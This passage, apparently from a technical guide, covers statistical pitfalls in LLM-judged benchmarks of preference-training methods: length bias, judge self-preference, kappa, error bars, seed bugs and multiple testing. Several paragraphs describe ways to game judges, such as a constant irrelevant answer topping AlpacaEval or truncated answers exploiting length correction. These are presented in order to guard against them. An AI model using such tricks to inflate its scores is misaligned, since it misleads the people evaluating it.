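AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Asking a model for more detail was enough to raise its score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known correction for length, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, comparison model $b$ and prompt $x$, it predicts

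$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big).$$

The first term is the general difference in quality. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. The third term allows for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the comparison model. To get the corrected win rate, set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts:

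$$\text{corrected win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the quality term is −0.4, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.8, every answer is one standard deviation longer than the comparison answer, and the prompt term is zero. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the raw win rate is σ(0.21) = 55%. Without the length term, the win rate is σ(−0.4) = 40%, so the model's raw win rate is above 50% only because its answers are longer.

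Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking the same models for concise or detailed answers.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

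The correction works almost perfectly for Mixtral but leaves Claude 2.1 with a 12-point range. Across 38 models, it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The correction also assumes that extra length has no value of its own. If one method trains a model to include steps that users need, the regression may treat part of that improvement as length bias. Reporting the raw and corrected win rates with the average answer length lets readers see how much the comparison depends on this assumption.

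Correcting for length can create new ways to cheat. If someone cuts a model's weak answers down to a few characters, the regression can attribute their losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps $\phi_{m,b}$ small, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

Even with that penalty, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a "model" giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could reach top scores on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and called for anti-cheating safeguards. One inexpensive check is to include a constant answer as an extra model in every benchmark run. If it wins more than a handful of comparisons, the judge or its instructions need fixing before anyone looks at the other scores.

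Researchers still report length-controlled AlpacaEval, but its judge and comparison model are now very old. Arena-Hard 2.0 uses a similar regression with more terms to correct for markdown as well as length. Its judge compares each pair of answers in both orders and chooses one of five verdicts, from a clear win to a clear loss. The comparison answers come from o3-mini for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the creative-writing prompts. JudgeArena, released in August 2026, lets researchers run these benchmarks with newer open judges such as Gemma 4 31B.

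### The judge's own style

Judges may also favour answers by their own model or related models. This is hard to measure, because a strong judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with separate judgements of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) checks whether a judge favours its own wrong answers more than the wrong answers of an equally capable model, since without such a baseline, ordinary mistakes on hard questions look like favouritism.

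Dubois and colleagues had three judges score the same models against GPT-4 Turbo, and their results allow a rough estimate of how much a judge favors its own answers. When the judge changed from GPT-4 Turbo to Mistral Large, Mistral Large's own win rate rose by 12.8 points, while the other three models gained 6.9 on average. The difference of about 6 points could be self-preference. The same calculation for Claude 3 Opus gives about 8.5 points. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

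Hiding the models' names from the judge is an easy precaution, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels alone can bias a judge in either direction. Using a judge from a different model family is more reliable. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does not let judges score their own answers, but still has to account for judges that favour other models from their own family.

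In a comparison of alignment methods, the trained models usually share a starting model, so a judge's bias toward that model family affects their scores about equally. A judge that shares biases with the training labels is a greater risk. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, so a method that fits those scores more closely may do better when GPT-4 is also the judge, even if people wouldn't notice an improvement. A benchmark should therefore avoid judges related to the model that labelled the training preferences.

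### Why the biases matter more for methods than for products

A judge's biases, such as a preference for long, well-formatted answers, can easily distort a comparison of how well two methods learn from preferences. Someone choosing between two chatbots may not care why the judge prefers one, and if users also like such answers, the judge may even predict their choice.

Preference training tends to lengthen answers, because open preference data and many reward models favour longer ones. A method that optimises harder for these signals is likely to produce longer answers. If the judge also favours longer answers, it scores the method higher for learning a flaw in the training data.

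Correcting for answer length changed the rankings on the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024. A Mistral model trained with DPO and another trained with KTO both wrote answers about a quarter longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. After the correction, the DPO model's win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and the KTO model's from 33.2% to 29.7%, and each lost eight places. An older GPT-4 version with answers about half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's gained 20 places. Feuer and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter model that ranked above GPT-4 on Arena-Hard by giving long, bland and polite answers to everything.

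Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its raw win rate by 14 points without any training. Alignment methods often differ by only a few points, so a modest difference in answer length can create or hide a gap between them.

### Cohen's kappa and the study of 21 judges

Agreement with human labels is the usual evidence that a judge is good enough, but some agreement happens by chance. Suppose a judge and a person compare answers A and B to 100 prompts:

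| | Person prefers A | Person prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge prefers A** | 58 | 12 |
| **Judge prefers B** | 12 | 18 |

They agree on 76 prompts. But each prefers A 70% of the time, so two people choosing at random with those frequencies would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.76 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.43,$$

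where $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck. If each had preferred A half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 76% would give a kappa of 0.52.

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people was 79 to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge.

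Chance explains only part of this gap. Raw agreement leaves out the pairs that people called ties, and kappa seems to include them. If a judge has 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.48, and chance agreement among the three possible verdicts is about a third, then the judge agrees with people on 0.48 × ⅔ + ⅓ ≈ 65% of all pairs. About 20 of the 37 points therefore come from including ties, and 17 from correcting for chance. Soumik, who counted ties, found agreement of 58 to 71% on MT-Bench, which fits this explanation. The judges' main weakness may be that they pick a winner when people see a tie.

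The table gives results for five of the judges. Repeatability measures agreement between repeated runs on MT-Bench, with 1 as the maximum. Position bias is how far one position's share of wins is from 50%, so 0.192 means that one position wins about 69% of the time.

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
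| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the most repeatable judges here, but they also have the strongest position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so running it again can't reveal this bias.

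A judge's rank also depends on the test. Norman and colleagues report a largest shift of 14 places in their summary, but in their full ranking Llama 3.3 70B falls 15, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. MT-Bench ranks mean little because all 21 judges score so close together. JudgeBench separates them much more clearly, but it tests only whether a judge recognises correct answers. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models, so those models may do better in normal use.

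Kappa falls further when the models under test are similar. Lushtaku and colleagues compared seven recent judges, using their standard instructions, with human votes between 20 strong models and found kappas of only 0.11 to 0.17. When they labelled 200 prompts by hand, their own kappa was 0.2. Models trained from the same starting point with different alignment methods can be at least as hard to tell apart, so a judge's kappa on MT-Bench probably overstates how well it will agree with humans when comparing them.

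### Replacing the judge and adding more votes

A newer judge isn't always a better one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited two series of judges in July 2026: Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They compared each model with the next larger or newer one on four data sets. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear gain, and only on two data sets, including LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. None of the steps between MiniMax releases made a significant difference. The newest release changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

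Repeating a judgement helps little because a judge tends to make the same mistakes each time. Yang and colleagues found that the errors of repeated votes had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax and at least 0.94 for Qwen3. Three independent votes would raise a judge's accuracy from 75% to 84%, but with an error correlation of 0.7, their formula gives only 75.5%. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have with independent errors. Two judgements per prompt, one for each order of the answers, are usually enough, and the rest of the budget is better spent on more prompts.

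Having two judges debate produced the largest gains in the audit, raising accuracy by up to 32 points. But when the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, so some of the apparent gain may come from correcting those false votes. A benchmark should log unreadable verdicts separately and report how many there were for each method.

Designers sometimes have to replace a judge. For example, OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o, the default judge for a multilingual version of Arena-Hard, in August 2026. Designers should save every model's answers so that a new judge can score all the methods again. If they compared one method's old scores with another's new scores, they couldn't tell the effect of changing the judge from a difference between the methods.

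## How small a difference the benchmark can detect

If another team repeated a comparison of two alignment methods with the same judge and different but equally good prompts, the win rates would differ slightly, because chance affects the results at four points in the process.

| Source of chance | What varies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Another draw of 500 prompts would suit each method a little better or worse | More prompts |
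| Answers | A model writes a different answer each time | More prompts, or several answers per prompt |
| Judge | Verdicts change between repeats, judge models and wordings of the instructions | More prompts for random errors, several judges for the rest |
| Training run | Another seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, produces a different model | More training runs |

More prompts help with the first three but not with the last. A benchmark with 10,000 prompts and one training run per method can precisely measure the difference between the two trained models, but it gives a poor estimate of the difference between the methods used to train them.

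### The standard error of a win rate

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test prompts as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar prompts. If a model wins a share $w$ of $n$ unrelated prompts, the standard error is $SE = \sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$, the same formula as for a category's accuracy. At a win rate of 50%, this is 2.2 percentage points for Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and 1.8 for AlpacaEval's 805. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so on Arena-Hard it runs from about 45.6% to 54.4%.

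Published standard errors are about this size. *AlphaPO* (2025), which introduces another variant of DPO, reports 1.25 to 1.47 points on AlpacaEval. These are a little below the formula's values, probably because AlpacaEval records how confident the judge is instead of a plain win or loss. *ConfPO* (2025) reports 1.3 to 1.7. On Arena-Hard, *AlphaPO* lists DPO at 34.1% (31.5 to 35.9) and SimPO at 32.8% (30.5 to 34.9), so that test doesn't show which is better. Another row lists DPO at 33.4% with an interval of 35.5 to 38.0, which can't be right because the interval doesn't contain the win rate. SimPO scores 35.4% in that row, so DPO leads if its interval is correct but trails if its win rate is.

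### Comparing methods on the same prompts

When two methods answer the same prompts, they tend to win and lose on the same ones, and this shared luck cancels when one subtracts their scores. Suppose DPO and SimPO each face the same comparison model on 500 prompts:

| | SimPO wins | SimPO loses |
|---|---|---|
| **DPO wins** | 190 | 75 |
| **DPO loses** | 50 | 185 |

DPO wins 53% and SimPO 48%. Treated as two separate experiments, the five-point gap has a standard error of 3.2 points, or

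$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2},$$

so it is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. A paired analysis instead gives each prompt a difference of +1, 0 or −1 and finds the standard error of the average difference:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A SE_B} = 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of results, about 0.5 in this example. The gap is now 2.3 standard errors from zero, which passes the usual threshold of 1.96. This gain requires only keeping the result for every prompt.

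Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. A reader can therefore roughly check a published gap even when the paper gives only one error bar. In one of *AlphaPO*'s comparisons, SimPO leads DPO by 42.1% to 39.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. If the length-controlled win rates have the same standard error as the raw ones, 1.4 points, the 2.9-point lead is about two standard errors, before counting variation between training runs. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may be less accurate for win rates.

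### Related prompts

The formulas above assume that prompts are unrelated. A benchmark that contains the same question in ten languages, or five rewordings of each request, holds less information than its size suggests. If groups have $m$ prompts each and results within a group have correlation $r$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,r.$$

With 100 groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 500 prompts give about as much precision as 167 unrelated ones. Miller's clustered standard error measures the effect of this correlation from the data by adding up the products of deviations within each group. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language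 Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method from two models to many.

Arena-Hard draws two prompts from each topic, which multiplies the variance of its score by at most 2, and probably by close to 1. The two verdicts on each prompt, one for each order of the answers, are much more closely related than verdicts on different prompts from the same topic. A standard error computed from the 1,000 verdicts needs to group these pairs, because treating all the verdicts as independent could make the confidence interval up to 1.4 times too narrow.

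### Several answers per prompt

Miller's formula for the number of prompts that a paired comparison requires separates the randomness of prompts from that of answers:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{\delta^2}.$$

The gap to detect is $\delta$, and $K$ is the number of answers each model writes per prompt. The variance $\omega^2$ comes from prompts that suit one model better than the other, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ come from the randomness of each model's answers. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%.

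In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions. He uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$, but his stated assumptions imply 1/12, which lowers the number to 727. Both figures assume that the answers add no randomness. With Miller's value for answer noise, detecting the same gap takes about 3,600 questions with one sampled answer per question, or about 1,450 with four.

For a fixed number of judgements, adding prompts still reduces the standard error more than adding answers per prompt. With the same values, 2,000 prompts answered once give a standard error of 1.4 points, while 500 prompts answered four times give 1.8. Extra answers are useful when the prompt set is fixed, as with a published benchmark. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang found that combining pairing and averaging reduced the smallest significant gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

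Setting the temperature to zero can remove this noise with less compute, but it changes the model under test. It can also make the prompts differ more, by turning a 60% chance of a good answer into 100% and a 40% chance into 0%. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the part of the variance that extra answers can't reduce.

Rerunning models on the same prompts measures how much their answers vary, but not how much the results depend on the choice of prompts. Some benchmarks base their error bars on such reruns alone. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalyses one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line tasks. The published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models that are adjacent in the ranking, but no pair remains separated when the intervals also account for the choice of tasks and of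 the software that runs the model.

### How judge errors shrink a win rate

Suppose people prefer method A's answer on a share $w$ of prompts, and the judge picks the answer that people prefer with probability $a$, whichever method wrote it. The judge votes for A in two situations: when A is better and the judge is right, and when A is worse and the judge is wrong. The expected win rate is therefore

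$$wa + (1-w)(1-a) = 0.5 + (2a-1)(w-0.5).$$

This is a special case of a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The judge's errors pull every win rate towards 50%. If the judge is right 70% of the time, $2a-1$ is 0.4, so a true win rate of 60% appears as 54%.

More prompts make the 54% more precise but don't bring it closer to 60%. They can still show that it is above 50%. Near 50%, the variance of one verdict is about 0.25, so the number of prompts for 80% power is

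$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(2a-1)^2\,(w-0.5)^2}.$$

With a perfect judge, distinguishing 60% from 50% takes 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.1² = 196 prompts. With the 70% judge, the apparent lead shrinks from 0.1 to 0.04, so it takes 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.04² = 1,225 prompts.

| Judge is right | True 60% appears as | Prompts to detect it | True 55% appears as | Prompts to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
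| 100% | 60% | 196 | 55% | 784 |
| 90% | 58% | 306 | 54% | 1,225 |
| 80% | 56% | 544 | 53% | 2,178 |
| 70% | 54% | 1,225 | 52% | 4,900 |
| 60% | 52% | 4,900 | 51% | 19,600 |

These numbers apply when the judge compares two methods directly. If the judge instead compares each method with a comparison model, detecting a 10-point gap between the methods' win rates takes about as many prompts, provided that Wang's rule holds. But judge errors weaken the correlation between the two sets of results, and with no correlation the number of prompts doubles.

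A judge that agrees with human voters 70% of the time is realistic. On 4,676 Chatbot Arena votes, Messing found that a single judge model agreed with the voter 67 to 68% of the time. Averaging three judges and five wordings of the instructions raised agreement to between 69.6% and 72.5%, depending on how the judges scored the answers. At 72.5%, the number of prompts needed to detect a true win rate of 60% falls from about 1,700 to 970, but each prompt requires fifteen judgements instead of one. Where new prompts are available, adding them and keeping a single judge takes fewer judgements in total.

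Spangher and colleagues based their ranking on 200 prompts and a judge that was roughly 70% accurate. With that setup, the test can reliably detect an improvement only if a method's true win rate against the starting model is at least about 75%.

### Judge errors that favour one side

The shrinking formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often in both directions. This assumption fails if the judge has a bias that favours one method, such as a bias toward long answers when one method writes longer ones. Suppose methods A and B each give the better answer on half the prompts, and the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time when it is A's but only 60% of the time when it is B's. A's expected win rate is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%, even though the methods are equally good. Adding prompts narrows the confidence interval around 60%, which makes the false lead look more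 certain.

Even without favouritism, a judge can be more accurate for one method than another. If two methods each truly beat the comparison model on 65% of prompts, and the judge is right 80% of the time for the first and 70% for the second, their measured win rates are 59% and 56%.

If people label some of the pairs, a designer can estimate the judge's two accuracies, $q_A$ when A is better and $q_B$ when B is better, and turn the judge's win rate $p$ back into an estimate of the true one:

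$$\hat{w} = \frac{p + q_B - 1}{q_A + q_B - 1}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.6 − 1) = 50%, as it should. But dividing by a small number magnifies every error, including errors in the estimated accuracies. With the 70% judge, 1,225 prompts, and 200 human labels split evenly between pairs where A is better and pairs where B is, the corrected win rate is 60%, with a standard error of 9 points. Using the 200 human votes alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points.

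Lee and colleagues worked out when this correction beats using the human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate in both directions, it must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena qualified, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the raw win rates were biased for all six models they studied, and the correction removed most of the bias. The corrected 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide for most comparisons of alignment methods.

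Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more efficiently than the simple correction. It starts from the win rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's score on the full test differs from its score on that sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches on real win rates, with people labelling 10% of the pairs. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the simple correction and 35 to 44 points wide with prediction-powered inference.

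Reusing a correction estimated from one model's labelled answers for another model saves money but is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. The correction divides by a quantity that is 0 when the judge does no better than chance. This quantity was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In one biology comparison, using the same correction for both models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence. Each method in a benchmark therefore needs its own human-labelled sample.

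### Uncertainty from the choice of judge

An error bar computed from one judge's verdicts measures uncertainty about how that judge would decide on more prompts. Messing tested such intervals against the average verdict of three judges, each given five wordings of the instructions. The 95% intervals contained that average about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the average verdict of one judge with one set of instructions.

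The choice of judge can affect absolute marks more than any other factor. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences between judges made up over 94% of the variance in average MT-Bench scores, even though prompts contributed more to the variance in single marks. Much of the difference between judges arises because some are more generous than others. That generosity cancels when the same judge marks two methods, so the 94% figure exaggerates the problem for comparisons. The judge may still be more generous to one method than to the other, and detecting this requires a second judge or human raters.

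In Messing's safety example, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each nearly halved the expected standard error at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats lowered it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

### Variation between training runs

A claim about a method also applies to future training runs, so it has to hold across seeds. Oh and colleagues trained each of their online DPO set-ups with three seeds. With GPT-5-mini or a strong reward model as judge, the win rates on harmlessness had standard deviations of 1 to 5 points. With a weak reward model, one set-up averaged 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points, because some runs collapsed.

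If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and each method has $R$ runs, the standard error of the gap between two methods is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{R} + \frac{0.25}{n}}.$$

The table gives the smallest gap in measured win rates that a benchmark would detect 80% of the time, assuming a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Runs per method | 500 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 points | 12.3 points |
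| 3 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

With one run per method, quadrupling the number of prompts barely reduces the smallest difference the benchmark can detect. With only three or five runs, the real smallest detectable difference is even larger than calculated, because so few runs estimate the standard deviation only roughly.

Wang warns against judging differences between models only by the variation between seeds. Two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds can differ by more than the choice of questions would explain, in which case one really is better than the other. The error from prompts, answers and judge is all that someone needs to choose between two finished models, but choosing a method for future use also requires the error from training.

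### Separability and agreement

Li and colleagues proposed two measures of how well a whole benchmark distinguishes models. *Separability* is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which means they redrew the judgements at random, with repeats, 100 times and recalculated the scores each time. *Agreement* compares the benchmark's ranking with a reference ranking, here Chatbot Arena's. A pair of models scores +1 if the benchmark and the reference both separate the two models and rank them in the same order, −1 if they separate them but rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if either can't separate them. Agreement is the average score over all pairs.

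| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

The test covered 20 leading models of April 2024, which form 190 pairs. Arena-Hard separated 166 of these pairs, while MT-Bench separated 43. MT-Bench has 160 questions to Arena-Hard's 500, and many strong models get similar scores on its 10-point scale.

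The agreement figures don't fit their definition. A pair of models that MT-Bench can't separate scores 0, so the benchmark's agreement can't exceed its separability of 22.6%, yet the paper reports an agreement of 26.6%. Li and colleagues probably left some pairs out of the average, such as those that Chatbot Arena itself doesn't separate. The large difference between the benchmarks would remain either way.

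Requiring non-overlapping intervals is also a strict standard. When two models' scores have equal standard errors, their intervals don't overlap only if the gap is at least 3.9 standard errors, while a paired test with a correlation of 0.5 requires 2.0. If users keep the results for each prompt, they can therefore detect gaps about half as large as those needed for non-overlapping intervals. But the 20 models ranged widely in quality. Two methods applied to the same starting model usually produce models much closer in quality, so the 87% separability doesn't apply to them.

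Li and colleagues added a third measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a model is better and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and confidence improves the score only when the prediction is correct. A correct prediction scores 0.01 if made with 90% confidence and 0.16 if made with 60%. Arena-Hard scored 0.069, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11.

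### A controlled comparison from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* set out to test alignment methods with proper statistics. Its software, OXRL, runs 51 algorithms with the same code except for the loss. The main study covers eight algorithms and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Instruct, and the whole project took about 240 training runs. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the GSM8K training problems. The table gives the share of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems that each model solved. SGRPO is a version of GRPO. The study didn't run every method at every size.

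| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO ranks last among these methods at the three smaller sizes but first at 7 billion parameters, while SFT falls from first at 3 billion to last at 7 billion. The 7B models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and the smaller ones used full training. In a comparison at 3 billion parameters, LoRA and full training gave similar results, so LoRA probably doesn't explain the reversal.

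The scoring rule explains part of it. These are "strict" scores, which count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. "Flexible" scoring extracts a number from anywhere in the text.

| Method, 7B | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Under flexible scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth and DPO leads. SFT still comes last, so its decline with model size looks more reliable than SimPO's rise. At 3 billion parameters, the starting model scores 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. SFT improves the strict score to 18.0% but lowers the flexible score to 44.3%, so a reader who saw only the strict scores would conclude that training had helped.

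SimPO's settings may also have hurt its results. The study used a β of 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO. DPO multiplies β by a sum over the whole answer, while SimPO multiplies it by a per-token average, so the same value gives SimPO a far weaker signal.

The study also reports that the ranking changes on MATH, a harder test with 5,000 problems, where SimPO rises to second. But that order is indistinguishable from chance, because the best and worst of the five methods differ by only 0.54 points and the standard error of a single score is about 0.6.

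### Identical runs from different seeds

The study at first found no variation between seeds. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved exactly 51.18% of the problems with each of three seeds. The cause was a component of the training library PyTorch that shuffles the data. It uses seed 0 by default, and OXRL never passed it the new seed, so every run used the data in the same order and most produced the same model.

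With the bug fixed, three DPO runs scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original score. SimPO, which had scored 43.4%, now scored between 36.9% and 41.1%. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs differed by four points. The ranking of the methods stayed the same at both sizes.

The study reran nothing at 7 billion parameters, so the results in that column of the table, including the reversal, rest on effectively one training run per method. SimPO's strict lead over DPO there is 2.0 points. The choice of questions alone gives that lead a standard error of about 1 point, and SimPO's three corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters spanned 4.2 points. A standard deviation of exactly zero between seeds is always a reason to check that the runs differ.

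### Twenty variants and the problem of many tests

The study's second claim is that none of the other 19 methods in a set of 20 DPO variants beats DPO itself. Each variant was trained five times at 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives some of the GSM8K results.

| Variant | Average | Standard deviation | Lead over DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
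| SPPO | 52.6 | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good. A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as significant, but 19 independent tests of equally good methods would produce at least one such value 62% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 19 = 0.0026. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at this threshold, and it is worse.

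Bonferroni is the strictest common correction. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, offers two milder ones. Holm's method relaxes the threshold slightly after each significant result. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the share of false alarms among the significant results, rather than the chance of any false alarm. SimPO is still the only significant result when either method is applied to the published p-values.

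But a failure to find a difference is informative only if the test could have found one. The standard error of ORPO's lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2 + 2.27^2}{5}} = 1.05 \text{ points}.$$

With so few runs, a variant needs a lead of about six standard errors, or roughly 6 points, to pass the threshold of 0.0026. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points is too small. The interval around that lead at the corrected threshold runs from about −2 to +10 points, which includes both a small loss and a very large gain. A variant would need a true lead of about 8 points to pass 80% of the time.

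According to the study, its five seeds give 80% power to detect a gap of 1 point. But if both groups have DPO's standard deviation of 2.3, the power to detect that gap is about 10% at the ordinary significance threshold and under 1% at the corrected one. So although no variant was significantly better, the study's advice that developers can safely stay with plain DPO doesn't follow from that result.

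Even the standard deviations are doubtful. Twelve of the 20 variants ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, which suggests the same bug. Yet every variant's scores varied between seeds, and identical models that always output the most probable word should get identical scores. DPO's standard deviation was 2.3 points here but well under 1 point in the three corrected runs. If the smaller value is right, ORPO's lead would probably be significant, but confirming that would require new ORPO and DPO runs on the corrected code.

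These results also come from mathematics tests. The study's other tests cover general reasoning, where the methods differed by less than half a point, and none measures which answer people prefer. In *AlphaPO*'s experiments with Llama 3 8B, AlphaPO scored 45.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, SimPO 42.1% and DPO 39.2%. DPO therefore ranked last of the three, although it ranked first of them on the mathematics tests. The tuning also differed, so the type of test may not be the only reason for the change in rank.

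A better-powered version would not be expensive. If DPO's standard deviation really is 2.3 points, about a dozen runs each of ORPO and DPO would be enough to confirm a 4-point lead at the corrected threshold. Detecting a 1-point lead would take about 150 runs of every variant, or 3,000 in all. At the study's rates, those 3,000 runs would take about 1,700 hours on one H100 processor, including evaluation, and cost about $5,000.

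## Whether the scores predict what they are meant to predict

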